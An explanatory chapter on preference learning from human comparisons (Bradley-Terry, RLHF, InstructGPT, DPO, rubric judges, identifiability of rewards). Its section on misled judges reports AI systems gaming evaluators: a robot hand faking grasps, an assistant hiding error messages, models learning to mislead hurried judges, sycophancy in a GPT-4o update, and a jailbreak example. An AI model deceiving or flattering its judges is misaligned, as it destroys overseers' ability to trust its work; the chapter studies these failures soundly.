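People can often compare two attempts at a task they couldn't do themselves, whereas inferring a goal from behaviour requires someone who can do the task, even if badly. Almost anyone can watch the one-legged Hopper attempt two backflips and say which attempt came closer. Nobody can show it how to do a backflip, because nobody has a body like that, and few people could write down which joint angles and speeds make a backflip good. Plenty of people who couldn't write a funny wedding speech can also tell which of two is funnier.

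Learning a reward function from such choices is called *preference learning*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. On simulated robots, comparisons also worked much better than scores even when a program supplied both without error, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

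The disadvantage is that a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so a machine usually needs hundreds or thousands of such choices.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the Boltzmann-rational rule for two options. It gives each option a score r and predicts

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

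As with the walker's two routes, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose the household robot has three ways of clearing the table. In A it washes the plates, in B it stacks them by the sink, and in C it leaves them on a chair. Its owner picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The gaps in score are ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20, so A scores 3.30 above C, and the model predicts that she would pick A over C about 96% of the time, even if she has never compared the two. Chess ratings work much like this, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

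The prediction assumes that all three options can be scored on a single scale. If she picked A over C only 80% of the time, no three scores would fit her choices exactly, and the fitted scores would be a compromise. The model also estimates the size of each gap from how inconsistent her choices are. If she picked A over B every time, her choices would show that she prefers A, but not by how much.

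### The training loop

People can't compare every possible trajectory, so Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two clips a person would choose. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two clips' totals into the probability of each choice. Training minimises the log loss, as in behaviour cloning, except that the network predicts which clip a person chose instead of which action they took.

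The whole method repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the recordings.
2. A person picks the better clip of each pair, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The program retrains the reward model on all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to get more reward from the updated model.

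Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their scores. They preferred to ask people about pairs on which the models disagreed, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because someone clicking quickly can make a mistake even when the better clip is obvious. The model then predicts 92% instead of 96% for a gap of 3.30, and never more than 95% for any gap. Without this assumption, one mistake on a pair with a gap of 10 would add a loss of 10 instead of 3, and the model would have to distort its other scores to reduce it.

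With 700 comparisons from a person, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in *Enduro*, a racing game, the program did better than the same kind of learner trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

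The backflip task had no true reward to compare the result against. The Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. At under four seconds each, the comparisons took much less time than writing a careful reward function would have. However, the researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it.

The reward model made this practical. Without it, a person would have to score everything the robot did, which would take hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model reduced the human feedback needed about a thousandfold.

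The comparisons have to continue during training. When people compared clips only at the start, a program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. DAgger addresses a similar problem by training an imitator on the states it reaches itself.

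### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors. They started with behaviour cloning, which meant fine-tuning GPT-3 on the contractors' own answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves time because putting four answers in order gives six comparisons, and putting nine in order gives 36. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry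 formula. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

In this last stage, the system treats each whole answer as one action and maximises

r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and β sets its strength. (In the Boltzmann rule, β measures how reliably a person chooses.) If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty for that answer is 2.30β. Its purpose is to keep the system near the kind of text that people actually compared, since a reward model can be badly wrong elsewhere.

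The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

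Contractors who took no part in the training preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who did, so the models hadn't simply learned the quirks of the people who trained them. Still, Ouyang and colleagues say the models matched the preferences of a particular group, mostly the training contractors and the researchers, rather than human values in general. The training contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

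### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF is complicated to run, because it involves training several networks and generating new text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward r, it is

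π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up π_ref · exp(r/β) over every possible answer, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β·ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and there is no need to add up every possible answer, which no computer can do. The remaining difference depends only on how much more or less likely the language model has become to give each answer. DPO adjusts the language model until these differences predict people's choices.

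For example, suppose β = 0.5 and training has made answer A three times as likely as before and answer B a third as likely. The reward gap is 0.5 × (ln 3 + ln 3) ≈ 1.10, which predicts that people choose A 75% of the time. If they do, training leaves the two probabilities unchanged. If they choose A more often, training pushes the probabilities further apart.

So DPO still infers a reward function, but it stores that function in the language model's own probabilities. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method makes training simpler and more stable. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest model in the study had only six billion parameters. Basic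 DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the continuing feedback that Christiano and colleagues found necessary in *Pong*.

### AI judges and written rubrics

A language model can make the comparisons in place of people. A developer gives it a short written standard, such as a description of a harmless answer, and has it choose between answers. Rafailov and colleagues checked how well GPT-4 could stand in for people. In their comparison of DPO with standard RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with a person's choice 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until the researchers also asked it which summary was more concise.

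By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of feedback used in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, a phrase that can cover choices by people or by AI systems. Two Chinese developers, one of them DeepSeek, have described their methods in more detail. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules or test cases are enough when an answer is easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with a *generative reward model*, which can reason about an answer before scoring it. The model that writes the answers also serves as this reward model.

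*GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with ordinary and generative reward models. It also reintroduces examples written by people, because models trained only on model-written text tended to become wordy and formulaic.

DeepSeek's judge works with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains systems to write research reports, shows how a rubric becomes a reward. A language model scores the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the program divides each score by 4 and takes a weighted average. Say the request is for advice on buying a dishwasher, and the rubric asks for running costs (weight 3), noise (weight 2) and the warranty (weight 1). A report that scores 4, 2 and 0 gets

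(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 ≈ 0.67

The rubric makes up half of the total reward. The rest is for format, citations and use of the search tool, so in principle a report could earn half the reward without meeting any of the rubric's criteria.

A rubric is a written goal, and anything it leaves out doesn't affect the score, just as with the programmer's list of penalties for the dinner table. But a rubric only has to cover one request, rather than everything the system might do, and the judge can interpret ordinary words like "clear" or "polite" that a programmer would struggle to turn into a formula.

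Comparisons can also help improve rubrics. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates between training one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Each model receives a reward when the resulting scores rank the answer people preferred above the other, so people's choices still determine what counts as a good rubric.

*Rubricon* (2026) tested automatically written rubrics on HealthBench, a set of health questions. It trained two copies of a small language model on 1,204 prompts, one with the paper's rubrics and one with those of the strongest earlier method, and graded both on 500 new prompts using rubrics written by experts. The first copy scored higher at every stage of training. This is good evidence that the paper's rubrics were closer to the experts' than the earlier method's were, but a high score on an expert's rubric doesn't guarantee good advice to a patient.

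### Other behaviour as a choice

A household robot will rarely get comparisons alone. Its owner might show it how to clear the table, push its arm away from a glass, and switch it off as it heads for the jigsaw. Jeon and colleagues call each of these a *reward-rational choice*. Their formula extends the Boltzmann-rational rule:

P(c) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she chose, and the sum runs over all the options c′ she had. The new part is ψ, the *grounding*, which translates an option into a trajectory. Without it, the reward function couldn't score a person's push or button press, because it only scores what a robot does.

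| What the person does | Her options | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two attempts | The two attempts | The attempt she picked |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she showed |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or letting it continue | The movement so far, followed by standing still |
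| Scolds the robot | Praising or scolding | The behaviour she had expected instead |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state she could have left the room in | The pasts that would have led to that state |

Considering what else people could have said or done often changes what the evidence means. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Similarly, a spotless carpet suggests that people have been walking around it, if walking on it would have left visible footprints.

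Because every kind of evidence now has a probability, the robot can combine them by multiplying. Suppose it is unsure whether its owner minds noise. She picks the quieter of two attempts, which has a probability of 75% if she minds and 50% if she doesn't. Later she switches the robot off while it is clattering plates, which has a probability of 60% if she minds and 20% if she doesn't. Starting from even odds, the robot should now be

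0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

sure that she minds.

The robot can also work out which kind of question would teach it most. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations on small grids, demonstrations were most useful when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for refining what it had learned. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated people in this test never made mistakes. InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second, but it learned to copy the demonstrations instead of inferring a reward from them.

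The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known. A headache that evening might explain both why the owner chose the quieter attempt and why she used the switch. The second piece of evidence would then add little to the first, and the robot's confidence should be closer to the 60% that the comparison alone supports. The robot also needs a separate β for each kind of evidence, because a hurried push is a less reliable guide to what she wants than a comparison she has thought about.

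A robot can misread even a simple choice if it doesn't consider the person's actual reason. Suppose a robot is clearing the table and someone switches it off because the phone is ringing. If the robot assumes the person chose between stopping and continuing based only on the reward of its movements, it will infer that it was clearing the table badly. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

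## What if the people judging are misled or disagree?

A robot can misread a person's choice, but the person can also be wrong about what the robot did. When she compares two attempts, she can only report how they look to her, so training rewards whatever makes an attempt look better to her.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example of judges being misled. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding something. The judges rewarded this because the two look much the same on a flat screen. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

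The hand could learn this without any notion of a judge, because some of its movements happened to look like grasping, people chose those clips, and training made those movements more common.

### Judging from part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference learning does when the judge sees only part of what happened. She gets some observations o, such as a log of messages, and forms a belief about which trajectory s produced them. She then compares attempts by what she expects them to be worth:

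G_obs = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where G(s) is the true return of a trajectory and B(s | o) is the probability she gives it after seeing o. Standard preference learning assumes that she saw everything, so it takes G_obs for the true return and trains the policy to maximise it. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they all measure appearances. DPO has the same problem.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the judge overestimates the results more than she would under the best policy, which makes the policy look better to her. In *overjustification*, she underestimates the results less than she would under the best policy, but the results are worse because the system has sacrificed too much to make a good impression. They give the example of a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting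 with a supervisor going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They also prove that if the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, it must show at least one of these faults, provided the same events always produce the same observations.

One of their examples shows both. A software assistant installs a driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install a larger package, which is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can also switch off error messages, but a hidden failure is worth one point less to the user than a visible one. The user sees only the log. If the log ends after the driver, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure.

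Suppose the second installation works half the time, and she considers the two explanations of a short log equally likely. A hidden failure is really worth 1 − 6 = −5, but to her it looks like 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The averages are then:

| What the assistant does | True return | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the package and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
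| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the assistant that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious user would avoid this, because if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, showing errors would look better to her than hiding them. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the package installs only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point, but she would value that at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, and she values it correctly, so training teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to keep the log free of suspicious gaps. This is overjustification, and it leaves her 3.5 points worse off on average than if the assistant had stopped.

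If the designer knows what the judge believes when she sees each log, the training algorithm can correct for those beliefs by looking for a return function that explains her choices given them. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four versions of their examples. Ordinary preference learning chose the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the version that still failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the judge's preference between the two couldn't be inferred from her choices.

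Real judges are harder to model because their beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the things they care about. They also prove that small mistakes about a judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred return, as long as the judge's choices contain enough information to determine it.

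### Answers that convince without being right

A judge can also have all the relevant information and still miss an error because she is short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit this during ordinary training. They compared each of two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs.

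For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which model had produced the output. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes.

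They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model fitted to judgements of this task and once with one fitted to general preferences between chatbots. The programming reward stood in for a hurried person by checking only whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
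|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the general-preferences case. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random.

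The judges' comments suggest how this happened. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

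These error rates show that people in a hurry can be talked into wrong answers, but they are poor evidence of how often normal RLHF teaches a model to do it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

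*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results similar to those of Wen and colleagues. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

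The obvious response is to help the judges. A second model can criticise the answer, write tests for the code or break the task into pieces small enough to check. Two models can also argue opposite sides in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did so in a 2022 study of critiques. The white lines in the grasping task also helped the judges, but the researchers could add them only because they had already noticed the illusion.

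Another option is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried a probe on the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. The bugs may have affected this result too, since it came from the same models.

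Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort with a few more demanding ones in which the judge sees everything. They also want judges to be able to question the system about what it did. But a system that gains from looking good could give false answers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find out what it has learned about the situation.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

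People also misjudge answers because they like being agreed with. A model that tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth is called *sycophantic*. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the research. In a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models would support either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they were given. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in the comparisons carries over to the reward model, and then to the behaviour of the system trained on it.

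The best-documented case in a real product is from April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went wrong. The company had been training the model on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

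Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 2 points above flattery, and the thumbs data score flattery 3 points above the correction. If the thumbs data get 30% of the weight, the correction scores 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points higher overall. At 45%, flattery scores 0.25 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

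The new version flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

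The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on those measures whether or not its answers are any good. Apart from the testers' unease, all the evidence came from approval or from tests built for other problems. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block future releases over behaviour like this, even when the user trials looked good.

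In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That suggests asking people later, once they know how things turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit her job can press thumbs-up within seconds but may not know for months whether the advice was good. In the installation example, the user would only have to try running the package to find out. A hidden failure would then get its true score of −5, and showing errors would score 3.5, compared with 3 for hiding them.

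Waiting months for each judgement would make training very slow, and by then many other things will have affected how the job turned out. *RLHS* (2025) instead simulates hindsight by showing the judge a prediction of the consequences. This moves some of the difficulty into the simulation, since a wrong prediction will mislead the judge.

### When judges want different things

Judges with full information and plenty of time can still disagree, as the contractors who trained InstructGPT often did. A standard reward model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. Some of it will be noise, but some will come from people wanting different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the judgements but isn't recorded, such as who the judge is, how she understood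 the instructions, or what day it was.

Suppose five flatmates share the household robot and compare three ways of dealing with the plates after dinner. Three of them rank washing the plates straight away first, stacking them by the sink second and leaving them on the table last. The other two are light sleepers who hate the noise of washing, so they rank stacking first, leaving second and washing last. The robot sees all their choices mixed together, with each pair of options coming up equally often.

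Washing beats stacking 60% of the time and leaving 60% of the time, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. Stacking beats washing 40% of the time and leaving 100% of the time, which averages 70%. Leaving the plates wins 20% of its comparisons. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these choices and set washing's score at 0, stacking gets about 0.31 and leaving gets −1.24. The robot will therefore stack the plates, though three of the five flatmates would rather it washed them. The model also predicts that stacking beats washing 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

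Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens. With enough data and a flexible enough model, preference learning ranks options by how often they win on average against all the others. This ranking is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives more points to the options she ranks higher. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the rule can fail to choose an option that would beat every other one head to head, as washing does here.

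Stacking is arguably a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on an option that nobody wants most, which is harder to defend. If the designer had not included leaving the plates on the table, washing would have won. The rule also rewards lying. If the three who like washing pretend to prefer leaving the plates to stacking them, stacking drops to 40%, leaving rises to 50%, and washing wins with 60%.

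An election has a fixed list of candidates, though, while a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers, and those answers change during training. The survey credits this point to Dai and Fleisig. This difference makes the hidden vote harder to analyse, because training partly determines which answers are compared.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students, most of them from well-off families, apply to university. The well-off students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, yet 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the poorer students gained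 only 1 point, the average would be −0.6 but the comparisons would be exactly the same, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart using the comparisons alone.

Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always better, since it can let the people with the most extreme feelings decide the outcome. Disagreement is also sometimes harmless, because if the hidden influences shift each option's value independently and by similar amounts, preference learning will generally still rank the options by their average value.

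### Separate models, or one that records disagreement

If the designer knows which group each judge belongs to, she can fit a reward model for each group. In the flatmates example, this would recover both rankings exactly. She would still have to decide how to combine them, but she could do it openly instead of leaving it to the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested something close to this on the set of comparisons that Sharma and colleagues studied. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan's team fitted one reward model to each half and a third to the whole set. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe refusal, using *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One was a request for an encyclopaedia article about the tools needed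 to cut down a stop sign.

The reward model fitted to helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The one fitted to harmlessness judgements did so only 3.7% of the time, but it identified the more helpful of two ordinary answers just 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The model fitted to both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases and identified the more helpful answer in 68.2%. It could therefore still favour a harmful answer that was very helpful.

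Often nobody has recorded which standard or group a judgement came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues handled this by having the reward model give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range means that judges probably disagree about the answer because of something the data doesn't record. The answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the two halves of the data separately, but only 53% on the combined data, so the method detected the mixture without labels showing which half each judgement came from.

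The designer can then have the system judge each answer cautiously, by the bottom of its range. In the better of two versions, this cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. The caution was essential, because ranking answers by the middle of the range gave a 32.1% preference for harmful answers, worse than the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models' choices and didn't train a chatbot on them.

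This kind of caution makes sense when one group of judges is looking out for harm. But if people simply have different tastes, it could let a small group that strongly dislikes an option block it for everyone else.

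## Does the evidence single out one goal?

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so a robot may be unable to tell what its owner wants even if it can watch her for as long as it likes and knows exactly how her goals lead to her choices. This can happen even if nobody misleads her and she lives alone, with nobody to disagree with her. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if enough evidence would single it out.

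Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two reward functions would make the robot do the same thing in every situation it will ever meet, it doesn't matter which one it learns. Ambiguity causes trouble when two reward functions match on everything the robot has seen but differ on something it meets later.

### Rewards of zero and rewards on different scales

Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so a perfect chooser's behaviour can never rule this goal out.

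The Boltzmann-rational rule usually excludes the possibility that a person cares about nothing, because it predicts that such a person will pick every option equally often. Under this rule, an owner who washes up on 69% of evenings and only stacks the plates on the rest must prefer washing.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves a perfect chooser's behaviour unchanged, and a Boltzmann-rational person's too if we divide β by that number, as with the walker's two routes. A robot that maximises the rescaled reward will act the same way, so this ambiguity is harmless until somebody adds the reward to another one. If the robot serves two flatmates and adds up their rewards, the arbitrary scales determine whose wishes count for more.

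### Moving a reward to an earlier step

*Potential shaping* changes the rewards much more drastically without changing any choice. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. It gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and repays it on leaving.

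Suppose an agent stands in front of a door and has a discount factor of 0.9. Action a leads through the door to a middle state, which earns nothing, and the next step earns 1. This route is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the start. Action b leads through a side room, which also takes two steps but is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the door. Now suppose the middle state has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0.

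| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the door | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = +4.5 | 4.5 |
| On from the middle state | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The route through the door is now worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, exactly as before, and it still beats the detour.

This works for any potentials. The deduction one step later cancels the bonus for entering a state, so over a whole plan only −Φ of the starting state remains. The total reward of every plan from that state changes by this same amount, which leaves choices unchanged because they depend only on the differences between plans' totals. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case when the task never ends. For example, with a discount of 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward at every step.

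### The locked door

Many algorithms store a reward for each state and action and leave out the state that follows. In the example, such an algorithm could learn a reward of 4.5 for pushing the door from the starting state. Suppose somebody then locks the door, so that action a leaves the agent where it was. The agent can push again and again, and the learned reward for doing so is

4.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.81 × 4.5 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

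Pushing a locked door has a true reward of 0, and the detour is still worth 0.5. But a robot with the learned reward will keep pushing forever, because it gets 4.5 for each push and never reaches the next state, where the −4 would offset it.

Storing the next state as well would tie the bonus to reaching the middle state, so a robot that stayed put wouldn't get it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this fuller form of potential shaping never changes how a reward function ranks policies, even in a different world, as long as the discount stays the same. However, the robot then has another gap to fill, because it has never seen anyone push a locked door, and any reward for doing so fits the evidence.

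The same gap appears when an action's result is uncertain. Suppose the owner carries all the plates at once and drops them 10% of the time. Perhaps she values a safe trip at 2 and a dropped stack at −8, so a trip is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 on average. Or perhaps the trip is worth 1 to her whatever happens to the plates. If rewards can depend on the action as well as its result, both versions predict the same behaviour. But for a clumsier robot that drops the plates half the time, a trip is worth −3 on average under the first version and still 1 under the second.

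Requiring rewards to depend only on the state helps in some worlds but fails in the small one with the door. If the side room also gets a potential of 5, the agent earns 4.5 in the starting state whichever way it goes, and 5 less than before in the next state. The two routes are still worth 0.9 and 0.5, and standing at a locked door still earns 4.5 a step. So adversarial IRL needs more than a state-only reward and actions whose results are certain. Kang adds that the states must be connected in the right way and well covered by the data, and that training must reach its exact end point. The ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

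### What behaviour leaves open

The size of the ambiguity is known exactly for a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which leads to the Boltzmann formula. Two reward functions over states and actions produce the same behaviour from her in a given world if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of choice, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it in 2021 for this kind of behaviour, called *entropy-regularised*.

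With the person's policy π in hand, anyone can write down all the reward functions that fit. Choose any number V(s) for each state and set

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]

where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that might follow. In a world with 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies only four independent facts per state, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. So 1,000 numbers remain free, however long the robot watches.

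Several rewards can fit the same evidence, and whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate compared how far different kinds of behaviour narrow down the reward with how far it must be narrowed down for different uses.

| Behaviour observed | Enough to find the best policy in the same world? | Enough to rank every policy there? | Enough for a changed world? |
|---|---|---|---|
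| Every best action in each state | Yes | Almost never | No |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised choices | Yes | Yes | No |

A robot needs the full ranking of policies when it can't carry out the best one. Suppose the owner most wants the plates washed, but the robot can't wash them. If she always chooses the best option, the robot can't tell from her behaviour whether she would rather have dirty plates stacked by the sink or thrown in the bin. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she will sometimes stack them and almost never bin them, so the robot can infer that she prefers stacking.

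If the world changes so that an action in even one state has slightly different results, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour rank the policies in the new world in almost opposite orders to each other. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect.

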